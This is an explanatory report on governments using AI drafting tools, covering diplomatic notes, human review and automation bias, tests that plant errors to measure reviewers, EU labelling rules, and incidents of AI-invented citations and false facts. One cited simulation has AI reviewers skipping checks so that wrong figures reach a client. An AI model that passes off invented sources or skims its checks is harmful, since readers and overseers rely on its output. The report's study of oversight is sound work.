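Both translations use the right words but mix up the roles, like the summary that swapped Arden and Belmar. A current model would be less likely to make this mistake. But the original Kannada post was correct and the platform translated it afterwards, so neither a better drafting tool nor a prior check by a Kannada speaker would have helped. The office could have posted its own English version beside the Kannada one, then checked how the post appeared to English-speaking readers. Any ministry that publishes condolences online can do the same.

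### Four remedies

| Remedy | What it is good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| State the cultural context in the request | Moving the draft away from the model's default style | Whatever the model has wrong about the country |
| Review by a native speaker or locally employed staff | Tone, allusions, refusals that sound rude | The reviewer's own blind spots |
| Back-translation | Swapped actors, lost negations, wrong numbers | Tone and level of formality |
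| Writing by hand | Showing personal attention | Whatever the writer doesn't know |

Naming the recipient's country may not be enough, because models don't always apply their cultural knowledge. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) gave models conversations with clues to the user's country, such as a French shop. After two clues, the models could name the country almost every time, but they often answered in the wrong units of measurement. Telling them to work out the user's background before answering largely closed the gap in the stronger models. *CultureForest* (2026), a test of reasoning about cultural norms, also found a gap between models' knowledge of norms and their ability to reason with them.

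The method used for units is easy to apply to manners, although manners are less simple. Before asking for a condolence letter, an official can ask the tool how people in the recipient's country usually express condolences, then correct the answer with a local colleague's help. The request for the letter should then describe the person as well as the country. "A retired Jordanian minister who has known our ambassador for ten years and has lost his brother" gives the model far more information than "a Jordanian".

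In back-translation, the official gives a second tool only the translated letter, asks for an English translation, and compares it with the original. This would expose a sentence that said the wrong person had died. It would miss an acceptance that should have been a ritual refusal, because "That's very kind, thank you" comes back unchanged, and a wrong choice between a formal and a familiar "you", because both come back as "you". A capable model may also tidy up a clumsy sentence, so that the English reads better than the letter the recipient will see.

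A native speaker is the best check on tone, but one reader is not always enough. The native speakers in the taarof test missed almost a fifth of the expected answers, and the heritage speakers missed two-fifths, so a colleague whose parents came from the country is not a full substitute for someone who grew up there. When ten professional annotators scored the same translations between Chinese and English for Tencent, their scores typically varied by about 16 points out of 100. Embassies have the fewest people to ask about less-resourced languages, and *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that agreement between annotators drops severely for those languages.

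Two people should read an important letter separately. A locally employed assistant may hesitate to correct an ambassador, so it is better to ask "How would the recipient feel when he reached this paragraph?" than "Is this all right?" Local staff are often not allowed to see confidential drafts, but the official can still ask them about a phrase or a custom, as long as the question doesn't reveal what the government intends.

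Writing a condolence letter by hand suits its purpose, but a newly arrived official will follow the customs of home, much as a model follows its defaults. A local reader therefore needs to check handwritten letters as well as AI drafts.

### The model and the newcomer

A model may be a better guide to a country than a newly arrived diplomat, and the evidence partly supports this. Eriksson and colleagues compared each model's estimates with individual respondents' own ratings. On average, the models were closer to the local norm than 46% to 82% of local people were. In the taarof test, DeepSeek V3 scored 68.6% with Persian prompts, compared with 42.3% for non-Iranians, although those participants worked in English. An official who speaks no Persian could use a tool to translate the request into Persian first.

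The comparison with local people favours the models because respondents gave their own opinions, while the researchers asked the models to predict the average. Many people who hold unusual views know what their neighbours think. The results also varied widely by country. GPT-5.4 was closer to the norm than 92% of respondents in one society but only 2% in another, and an official can't tell from a fluent answer how accurate the model is for their country.

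Much of the models' accuracy also comes from norms that most societies share, which the newcomer already knows. The newcomer needs to learn how the post differs from home, and the models are weak on differences between societies. They are also weak on change over time. When the researchers asked how norms had shifted over twenty years, three of the four models got the direction right about half the time, while always guessing "more permissive" would have been right 56% of the time.

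Nobody appears to have tested models against newly posted diplomats, or against the experienced ones in Kilburg's claim. Until someone does, the safest way to use a model is to raise questions. A newcomer can ask it which phrases in a draft might offend and why, then take the three most worrying answers to a local colleague. If the letter has to go out before a colleague is available, the model's warnings are better than nothing, and a short, plain message gives both the newcomer and the model fewer chances to make a mistake.

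## Whether the reviewing official really decides

Checks on facts, protocol and tone end with an official who approves the text or sends it back. The approval looks the same in the file whether the official compared the draft with the embassy's note or approved it between meetings without checking.

### Five conditions for a real review

A person included in an automated process, often called a "human in the loop", may not actually decide anything. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a book about AI systems that write software, points out that the person may see too little, become involved too late, have no practical way to check the work, or lack the authority to stop it. A ministry can check whether its reviewing officials face any of these problems.

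| Condition | What the reviewer needs | A sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Long enough to check the text before the deadline | Approvals come faster than anyone could read |
| Competence | Knowledge of the subject, the language and the tool's usual errors | Corrections only to grammar |
| Access to the source | The file, open beside the draft | The reviewer received the draft alone |
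| Authority to reject | The power to send a text back while the minister waits | Nobody can remember a rejection |
| A record | A note of what the reviewer checked and changed, and why it was good enough | A name and a date |

A low rejection rate is hard to interpret, because good drafts and careless reviewers both produce it.

According to the same book, telling reviewers to be more careful "treats attention as a personality trait". In studies it cites, people engaged more when checking took less effort or when an error seemed more serious. Placing each source passage beside the claim it supports reduces the effort, but a better display may not make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps. A new display showed the task's requirements and the agent's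 assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate.

### Workload, a good record and fluent prose

Automation bias leads people to act on a system's wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, covering aviation, medicine and the military, that traced both errors to how people divide limited attention. People skip independent checks most often when they have a lot on their minds, as an official does when reviewing the tenth parliamentary answer of the night.

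A long run of correct drafts also makes people less careful. An earlier research review found significantly more of these errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A more accurate tool may therefore help less than its error rate suggests. Suppose a tool makes an error in 10% of letters and reviewers catch 80% of those errors, so 2% of letters go out with an error. If a new model cuts the error rate to 4% but reviewers relax and catch only half the errors, 2% of letters still go out with one.

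*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of scans that radiologists rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced and to 46% among the most experienced. Everyone saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the fall came from that early run. It does suggest that experienced people are less likely to be misled by a wrong suggestion, though they still can be.

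The evidence on fluent prose is weaker. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that confident language strengthens automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

Reviewers' beliefs about the tool's accuracy also affect how carefully they check its work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a simulation in which the reviewers were apparently AI models, so its numbers may not apply to people. When 30% of drafts were faulty but the instructions put the error rate at 3%, reviewers looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in nine. When the instructions gave the true rate, reviewers looked something up every time and no error got through. Reviewers who looked up the relevant line always corrected it, so the failures came from lack of effort. A ministry that tells staff its new tool is very accurate may therefore discourage them from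 checking it.

### Two experiments with aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people take AI advice on a national-security question. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After some practice, each person had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft as friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then made a recommendation, and the person could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

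The chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. People also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds. Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. The 16% figure is also based on few people, as only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

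Short introductory courses might turn wary staff into overconfident ones. The State Department has trained roughly 55,000 people in generative AI, but they still need to learn when to question its answers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work*.

Future army officers did better on the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those with good advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the statistically adjusted rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public changed theirs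 at nearly the same rate for both.

Training may explain the difference, but so may the timing, because the cadets took the test in 2025 and the public took it in 2022, before chatbots became common. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure probably overstates distrust. The design would give the cadets about 524 easier rounds with AI advice, and the paper counts 516, nearly all of them, so the rejections seem to include rounds in which the person and the AI had agreed from the start.

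### People reviewing AI-written text

Approving a letter is very different from identifying an aircraft in ten seconds. Biro and colleagues studied a closer task, asking 20 primary care doctors to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the replies contained planted errors, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

Epocrates reports that the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited and that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors did not deal with the errors adequately. According to Medical Economics, all but one sent at least one reply containing an error. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. The experiment tested only reviewing, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have made fewer errors writing the replies themselves.

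In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) logged the clicks, scrolling and copying of 77 people who used a GPT-4 chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip. They had planted plausible false statements in the chatbot's answers. People who let more of these through tended to skip the initial reading, paste whole sections and keep returning to the chatbot's text. Some hesitated, asked the chatbot a follow-up question and then accepted the false statement anyway. People who let fewer through read the task carefully first and edited what they pasted.

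These are correlations, and the time limits were tight enough that participants needed the chatbot's help. But they point to a habit that officials can avoid, which is asking the tool "Are you sure?" This feels like checking but brings in no evidence from outside the tool.

People don't accept everything they receive, either. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health workers in New York used only 19.4% of the replies an AI drafted for them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where doctors who had a chatbot's help wrote notes almost indistinguishable from those of doctors who didn't, so they had evidently not copied the chatbot's assessments wholesale. Neither study measured how many errors people caught in the AI text they did use.

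### Green's case against oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents, including laws, official guidance and court rulings, and drew a harsh conclusion from earlier evidence. Some of the documents restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that a person can overrule the machine, and some demand "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

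Green first objects that people cannot do what these rules require. Perfunctory human approval is enough to satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions. People who can overrule an algorithm often do so badly, as when US judges overrode recommendations to release defendants and detained more people as a result. Explanations can increase trust in wrong advice, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Agencies also tend to adopt a tool because it outperforms their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its output, which may be harder than doing the task themselves.

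The second objection is that an oversight rule makes a flawed tool look safe. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer-generated risk score in sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is pointless if it never changes a sentence and raises all the original concerns if it does.

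Such rules also shift blame from leaders to the staff below them. Detroit police arrested a man after a false facial-recognition match, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigators. The chief had earlier admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the leaders who chose to use the system bore more of the responsibility.

Much of this evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which nobody can look up. A reviewer can, however, compare the date in a note verbale with the date in the file, so Green's first objection is weaker for visa notes than for an assessment of what another government wants. But a source helps only if the reviewer opens it, and the doctors missed most of the errors in their own field.

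Another reply, from Kahn and colleagues, is that some groups are much less prone to automation bias than others, perhaps because of training. They did not test training separately, so their results are encouraging but not a strong basis for policy.

A third reply is that imperfect review is better than none, because a reviewer who catches a third of the errors still reduces the number sent out. This is true if the ministry would use the tool either way. But if it would not have used the tool for a task without the promise of review, that promise may be the reason the errors exist. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved diagnoses, but wrong advice made the professionals less accurate than they were without AI advice.

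Green would keep the reviewer, but for high-stakes uses wants an agency to justify the tool in writing, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval before using it. Public review would be excessive for a tool that drafts parking notes, and a foreign ministry could not publish everything about its methods, but it could easily provide evidence that its oversight works. A ministry that requires an official to check every draft should also measure how many errors officials catch.

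### What the Ministry of Defence cannot count

Thomas (2026) reported on 13 November, after a freedom of information request, that the UK's Ministry of Defence leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information and does not centrally track AI use in policy documents. In April, the ministry had told parliament that officials could use approved tools to help draft policy and legislation but remained responsible for finalising and approving the results (Ministry of Defence, 2026).

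Leaving verification to the drafter can work well, because the drafter often knows the subject best. The lack of a document count is the bigger problem, because auditors cannot sample documents that nobody has listed.

The ministry has people whose job this could be. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), each of its component organisations has nominated a senior officer who must ensure that it has the right AI processes, policies and escalation methods. To test how policy documents are verified, an officer would first have to find those documents.

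The Telegraph ran 260 recent government publications through an AI detector, which classed 7% as wholly or partly AI-written and estimated that AI had written 85% of one Ministry of Defence report, according to AiF's *Telegraph*, a Russian account of the investigation. Such estimates can be wrong. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research in which widely used detectors wrongly flagged more than half of essays by non-native English writers. Even a perfect detector couldn't show whether an official had checked every AI-written line.

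### Approving work that nobody requested

The State Department's playbook describes plans for AI agents that work together without being asked, IBTimes UK reports. While a diplomat drafts a cable on visa policy, one agent might flag relevant guidance, another check related cables and a third suggest formatting.

An agent that notices a conflict with last month's instruction would help a tired reviewer, since people often skip that check. An official who asks a chatbot for a draft can compare the result with the request, but an official reviewing an agent's unprompted suggestions has no request to compare them with. That official approves a series of small changes, each of which may look harmless, and may never see how much the cable has changed since the first version.

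The official also cannot approve what an agent leaves out. If the agent checking for related cables flags nothing, the drafter may assume none exist. The agent should therefore list where it searched, so the drafter can see if it did not search, for example, files from before 2020.

A sensible arrangement needs approval at two points. Before the agents start work, a senior official should decide which sources they may read and which words they may comment on but not change. Once the cable is finished, the drafter should see every change an agent made since the last version a person wrote. The department should also switch the agents off where they add nothing. The New York health system generated drafts for every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, which gave its staff more to review.

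### Four safeguards

| Safeguard | What it is good for | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form a view before reading the draft | Keeping the official's own position | A few minutes per text | Easy to skip |
| A second reader | Errors the first reader missed | Another official's time | Each reader relies on the other |
| Volume limits | Protecting time to check | Slower replies or more staff | Managers can raise the limit |
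| Planted errors | Measuring how many errors reviewers catch | Preparation, and care that none go out | Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones |

An official can form a view before opening the AI draft by reading the incoming note and writing down, in two or three lines, the answer it needs. Green cites experiments in which asking people for a preliminary decision improved the results. Asking them questions after the AI has done its work has a weaker record.

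In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained one planted error each. One group first had to identify the assumptions behind the AI's plan, another had to say how the result would change if one step were different, a third did both, and a fourth got no questions. People asked only about assumptions accepted faulty work significantly less often than people asked only about a changed step, but neither group differed significantly from the people who got no questions.

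One adjusted analysis found that the assumptions group gave less accurate feedback than people who were given no questions. Participants considered the "what if" questions more helpful, but the group given those questions accepted faulty work most often. A ministry should therefore not choose its review form based on which one staff prefer.

If two readers each catch 60% of errors independently, 16% get past both. If the second reader relaxes after seeing the first one's approval and catches only 20%, that share doubles to 32%. The second reader should therefore work without knowing what the first one decided. Long clearance chains have the same weakness, since each office may assume another has compared the text with the file.

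Different readers find different errors, at least when they are AI systems. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. Litvak did not count false alarms, so the systems may also have flagged many correct passages.

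Volume limits protect the time reviewers need to check each draft, which the other safeguards assume they have. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that when reviewers have too much to read, institutions keep approving drafts at the usual rate, but without real review. A reviewer with three hours a day who needs 15 minutes for each draft can check 12. With 40 drafts, the same reviewer has four and a half minutes for each. A limit of 12 makes the shortage of time visible because the other 28 drafts have to wait, but that backlog will also make managers want to raise the limit.

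### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Only planted errors show whether the other three safeguards work. A ministry can put one known error into each of 20 real drafts that it has already corrected, then mix them with clean drafts in the reviewer's normal queue. The software must stop those 20 from leaving the ministry, even if the reviewer approves them.

Suppose the reviewer finds 12. The catch rate *p* is 12/20, or 60%, but 20 errors are a small sample. A standard formula gives the 95% interval for *n* errors, with *z* = 1.96:

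(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a reviewer who finds 12 out of 20 errors, this gives a detection rate of 0.584 ± 0.197, or about 39% to 78%. The reviewer may be missing fewer than a quarter of errors or more than half. A colleague who finds 15 of the 20 isn't necessarily better. Finding 60 out of 100 would narrow the interval to 50% to 69%, so it makes sense to pool results across a whole desk.

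The result also gives an estimate of how many real errors the reviewer missed. If the reviewer found nine real errors in the same period, a catch rate of 60% implies that there were about 15, so the reviewer missed about six. Using the ends of the interval instead of 60% gives a range of about 3 to 14 missed errors.

The test should include omissions, such as a missing reservation. It should also count how often the reviewer wrongly corrects an error-free draft, because someone who rejects everything would otherwise score 100%.

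Tests that use planted errors can overstate how well a reviewer catches real ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a test in which a language model inserted contradictions into research papers. People who read 50 of these contradictions found that 34% did not fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences, and the AI reviewing systems did worse on real mistakes than on planted ones. Reusing errors from the ministry's own past drafts should make a test of its reviewing officials more realistic.

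The frequency of planted errors is another problem, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* acknowledges this limitation in its own simulation. Reviewers are unusually alert when a quarter of the drafts are faulty. Planting one error in every hundred letters would be closer to normal work, but a reviewer who handles 50 letters a week would then need 40 weeks to see 20 errors. A ministry could plant more errors at first to estimate the catch rate, then fewer to see whether it falls.

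Reviewers should know that they will be tested, but not when. The results should go first to whoever sets the workload, because a catch rate of 60% at four minutes a letter may have more to do with the time allowed than with the reviewer.

### Who answers when review fails

Suppose Arden sends Belmar a note that grants fishing rights until 2037 instead of 2027. An inquiry finds that the AI drafting tool wrote the wrong year and that the reviewer approved 90 notes that day. Belmar will hold Arden to the note or ask for a correction, and it has no reason to care which program wrote it. The tool's supplier may owe Arden something under their contract, but Belmar has no contract with the supplier.

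Several people inside the ministry may be responsible for different failures. The reviewer is responsible for not checking the year if they had the file, enough time and the authority to reject the note. At 90 notes a day they did not have enough time, so the manager who set that workload is responsible for that. If tests had shown that the tool often gets dates wrong, the senior official who approved it for treaty matters is responsible for that choice. The minister is accountable to parliament for all these failures.

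Political responsibility is usually the clearest kind. The Ministry of Defence (2025) assured parliament that ministers sign off every answer to a parliamentary question. But a minister cannot personally check every figure, and the signature doesn't show who did. Rules that put the whole duty on front-line staff, such as the Home Office's requirement that caseworkers read all the evidence, make clear who must check, but they leave no one senior responsible unless they also require someone senior to provide the time.

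Holding reviewers personally responsible may improve their checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. But if reviewers have no time to check the work, making them accountable for it mainly gives the ministry someone to blame. A reviewer who receives 90 notes and has time to check only 12 should be able to record this and send the other 78 back to the manager unapproved.

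## Disclosure, records and correcting published errors

Whether an official properly reviewed a text can also determine whether a government has to tell the public that AI wrote it. Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires a label on text that AI has written or altered and that is published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has properly reviewed it.

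### The EU rule and its exception

The labelling duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU's amendments to the act that summer moved some deadlines but not this one, as Ravia and Hammer explain in *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations* (2026). The amendments delayed a separate duty on the providers of AI systems to mark output in a form that software can detect. For systems already on the market before August, that duty began on 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

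The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out its interpretation of the article, but only the Court of Justice can give a binding one. A text counts as published if a fairly large and open-ended group of unrelated people can read it. Professional correspondence and internal documents do not count, so a note verbale or a cable needs no label, but travel advice or a press statement on a ministry's website may need one.

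The exception has two conditions. First, someone with relevant knowledge must have examined the substance of the text, which includes at least checking its facts. Spell-checking, automated review and a quick approval don't meet this condition. Second, a person or organisation must be legally responsible for publishing the text, and the public should be able to find out easily who that is. In the Commission's examples, a weather institute has to label an AI-written storm warning, but a civil protection agency does not have to label a safety warning that one of its officials approved.

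The exception no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after the review. For example, if a press office approves a statement and a colleague then uses AI to shorten it for the website, the ministry has to review the shortened version or label it.

A ministry that follows these rules will label mainly the texts that nobody has properly checked. That gives it a strong reason to treat a quick glance as a review, and outsiders cannot tell the difference. A record of what the reviewer checked is the best evidence that the exception for reviewed texts applies.

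Canada's federal government changed its procurement terms after Deloitte, a consultancy, gave the province of Newfoundland and Labrador a 526-page health report with fake citations. Bidders must now disclose "all intended uses of AI and/or machine learning", according to *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations*. Under this rule, the buyer learns about AI use before the work starts, whereas under the EU's rule the reader learns about it afterwards. A ministry that buys reports needs a rule like Canada's, because its reviewers will check footnotes more carefully if they know whether AI was used to produce them.

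### Labelling a diplomatic message

Neither rule covers a note from one ministry to another, so each ministry has to decide for itself whether to label AI-drafted notes. A label could help the recipient. If Arden's note contains an oddly harsh verb, an embassy that knows AI was used may call to ask about it before telling its capital about an insult. Leaving out the label is risky because stray formatting or a watermark can later reveal the use of AI, and the omission then looks like concealment.

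On the other hand, a diplomatic note commits the state however the ministry wrote it, and a label disclosing AI use may look like an excuse prepared in advance. A recipient familiar with the EU's practice could take the label to mean that nobody had read the note. A label would also defeat the purpose of a condolence letter. If most notes carried one, recipients would soon learn nothing from it.

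The case against disclosing AI use to the recipient seems stronger for any note that an official has checked than for a courtesy translation, because the ministry wants the recipient to rely on every word of the note but not of the translation. A courtesy translation can carry a line such as "Machine translation; only the original is official", so that the embassy knows which version to trust. The ministry should still record every use of AI in its internal files.

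### Prompts, drafts and summaries as records

US regulations on federal records contain a useful test for drafts. An agency must keep a working draft if its author gave it to colleagues for an official purpose, such as approval or comment, and if it contains unique information that helps to explain a decision. The test is older than chatbots, but applying it to their output gives roughly these results:

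| Item | Keep it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for a routine letter | Usually not for long | The letter and the incoming note explain the decision |
| Prompt that sets out a position or options | Yes, if it is the only account of them | It shows what the official decided before the tool wrote anything |
| AI draft that only the drafter saw | Not under this test | An auditor may still need it to count corrections |
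| AI draft with comments from clearing offices | Yes | The comments explain why the text changed |
| AI summary that a decision-maker read | Yes, with the source | It shows what the person knew |
| Standing instructions built into a tool | Yes, every version | They affect every text the tool produces |

The first version of StateChat deleted each conversation after 24 hours, so users would have lost any prompt worth keeping unless they had copied it into the file.

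The public can sometimes obtain material that a ministry had no duty to keep. In the UK and the US, anyone may request recorded information that a government body holds, which can include drafts still on a server. Departments may refuse for reasons that include protecting foreign relations or internal policy discussion. In 2025, New Scientist magazine used the UK law to obtain ChatGPT conversations that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had in his official capacity. Officials should therefore assume that journalists may read their prompts.

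The Home Office was more restrictive about its asylum tool. It refused a request for the model's instructions for summarising interviews, according to the Open Rights Group's *Automating the hostile environment*. Those instructions affect thousands of cases, so the public interest in them is greater than in one official's prompt.

### The legal opinion on asylum summaries

The Home Office has also said that it will not tell asylum applicants when it uses AI in their cases. In a 2026 opinion commissioned by the Open Rights Group, barristers Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson concluded that not telling them is likely to be unlawful. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* sets out their reasoning.

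The main argument rests on procedural fairness, a principle of English common law. The barristers say that because a wrong decision can have grave consequences, applicants have a right to know that the Home Office is using AI and how, and to receive the summary. Applicants gave the interview, so they can spot mistakes in the summary. The barristers add that a caseworker who relies on a summary may overlook evidence or base a decision on a factual error, either of which can make the decision unlawful. They also argue that the department may have failed in its duty to investigate the tool's accuracy and its effects on decisions before using it.

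The Home Office does not appear to have replied directly. Its nearest response is the April rule that caseworkers must read all the evidence. If they follow it, the department could argue that the summary is only a working aid, like a colleague's notes. But the rule is not evidence of what a caseworker with a backlog actually read. The opinion also presents only one side's case, and no court appears to have tested it.

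Article 50(4) of the AI Act would not help these applicants even if the UK were still in the EU, because the summaries are internal. The Act does have other rules for high-risk systems. Sending each applicant the summary would cost little and give the Home Office another check on the summary's accuracy.

### Deloitte's invented references

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) published a review of the IT system that automatically penalises jobseekers, which Deloitte had written for A$440,000. Tadros and Karp (2025) reported in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* that the review cited three academic works that did not exist and quoted words that a Federal Court judgment did not contain. Someone could have caught the false citations by looking up each title, and the false quotation by searching the judgment for it.

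Christopher Rudge, an outside academic, identified the errors as hallucinations, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025). The press reported them in August, and the finance department later admitted that it had learned of them from the media.

A corrected version appeared on Friday 3 October, just before a long weekend in much of Australia. Deloitte maintained in its revised *Statement of Assurance* (2025) that the changes did not affect its findings. That may be true of the findings about computer code, but a reader cannot tell which of the other findings depended on a source that never existed. The department corrected the final report again in February 2026, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

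Deloitte refunded A$97,587, less than a quarter of the contract price, according to the Australian Greens' press release on the Senate hearing, *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). Some accounts say it refunded $290,000, but that seems to be the value of the whole contract in US dollars.

### A football match that never took place

On 24 October 2025 West Midlands Police gave a report to Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which advises on safety at sports grounds. The police wanted to keep supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv away from a match at Aston Villa. Their report described a match between Maccabi and West Ham in November 2023 that never took place. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, the chief inspector of constabulary traced the error to a search with Microsoft Copilot (Cooke,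 2026).

Cooke listed seven other inaccuracies. The report said Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river, but Dutch police said that one Maccabi fan had been thrown into a canal. It also said 5,000 Dutch officers were on duty at an earlier match in Amsterdam, but Dutch commanders said they had deployed 1,200. Cooke did not attribute these errors to AI and found that confirmation bias had influenced the police's case. People are less likely to check a false result that fits what they already believe.

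The fictitious match cannot explain the original ban, because the group had advised it on 16 October. AI may still have contributed to the decision. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) concludes that a police letter of 10 October contained questionable claims, some of them from an AI search.

Checking a fixture list would have exposed the West Ham error in a minute. The force also had a unit for validating intelligence, but some of the report's material never went through it. The Copilot search was unauthorised, so the senior officers who approved the report did not know it contained AI output.

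The Sunday Times questioned the report in November, and MPs asked about the match on 1 December. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the MPs that the force did not use AI. He first blamed "social media scraping", then in January blamed a Google search. He corrected his account in writing on 12 January. Poor records also made the inquiry harder. An officer had turned his handwritten notes of a call with the Dutch police into an email and thrown the notes away, and Cooke could not establish what the Dutch had said.

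Guildford stepped down that month. In August the IOPC, the police conduct watchdog, announced it was investigating him, three officers and a staff member. The staff member allegedly took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The watchdog stressed that the investigation may not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

### The State Department's map of Africa

In July 2026, the State Department's top health envoy showed a map of Africa with every country label wrong at an AIDS conference in Rio de Janeiro, according to Reuters' *US government map of Africa mislabels every country at global conference* (2026). The map showed Nigeria landlocked in the Sahara and Mozambique in the Horn of Africa. IBTimes UK's *Trump Staff Cuts Blamed After Watermarked OpenAI Map Mislabels Africa* (2026) adds that the slide was supposed to show six countries that receive US health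 funding, and that a senior Nigerian official was an invited guest at the session.

Emily Bass, a writer on AIDS, published screenshots, and Reuters found a watermark indicating that the map was made with OpenAI's tools. The department said a team member had hastily changed the slides before the event, and it took "full responsibility" for the confusion. Comparing the slide with an atlas would have revealed the problem. The procedural fix in the EU guidelines is a fresh review after any late change.

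Cameron Hudson, a former official, blamed staff cuts that had left junior employees without enough supervision. His explanation is plausible, but nobody has published an account of who approved the slides.

### How a state corrects itself

| Correction | When to use it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | The errors undermine the whole text | Other people keep their copies |
| Replacement note | One recipient has a note with a clear mistake | The recipient may still cite the first note |
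| Corrigendum, a formal list of corrections | A published text has a few wrong words or figures | Many readers of the original never see it |
| Apology | The error misled or offended someone | It leaves the text as it was |

South Africa withdrew its entire draft AI policy in April 2026 over invented sources. Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026) reports that at least six of the 67 sources were invented and that the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, called it "a major embarrassment". A reviewer who looked up 20 of the 67 at random would have had an 89% chance of finding at least one of the six. Days later the home affairs minister suspended two senior officials over hallucinations in a migration policy that the government had already approved, according to Dagens PS's *Två ministrar i blåsväder*.

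For a diplomatic note, the ministry should telephone the embassy first and then send a replacement. If Arden had granted fishing rights until 2037 by mistake, the main part could read:

> The Ministry refers to its Note 22 of 3 March 2027. In the second paragraph, "31 December 2037" should read "31 December 2027". The Ministry asks the Embassy to replace Note 22 with the attached corrected text, and regrets the error.

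This identifies the exact words and does not mention AI, because Belmar does not need that information. Arden must also tell everyone who received a copy and mark the old note as withdrawn in its own archive. Otherwise the drafting tool may retrieve the note next year as an approved precedent.

Arden cannot correct an agreed text alone. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the states concerned must first agree that the wording is wrong, and can then initial the change or exchange documents that record it. A state can sometimes argue that a mistake about the facts invalidates its consent to a treaty, but not if its own conduct contributed to the mistake. A ministry that relied on an unchecked AI summary would struggle to meet that condition.

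Sometimes another government makes the correction. In February 2023 the US State Department mistakenly sent journalists a G7 statement condemning Russia, apparently an old one. Japan, which chaired the G7, denied issuing it and informed Washington, and news agencies retracted their stories that evening (CanIndia News' *Japan says US mistakenly issues G7 statement on Russia* (2023)). No AI was involved, but same-day correction is a good standard.

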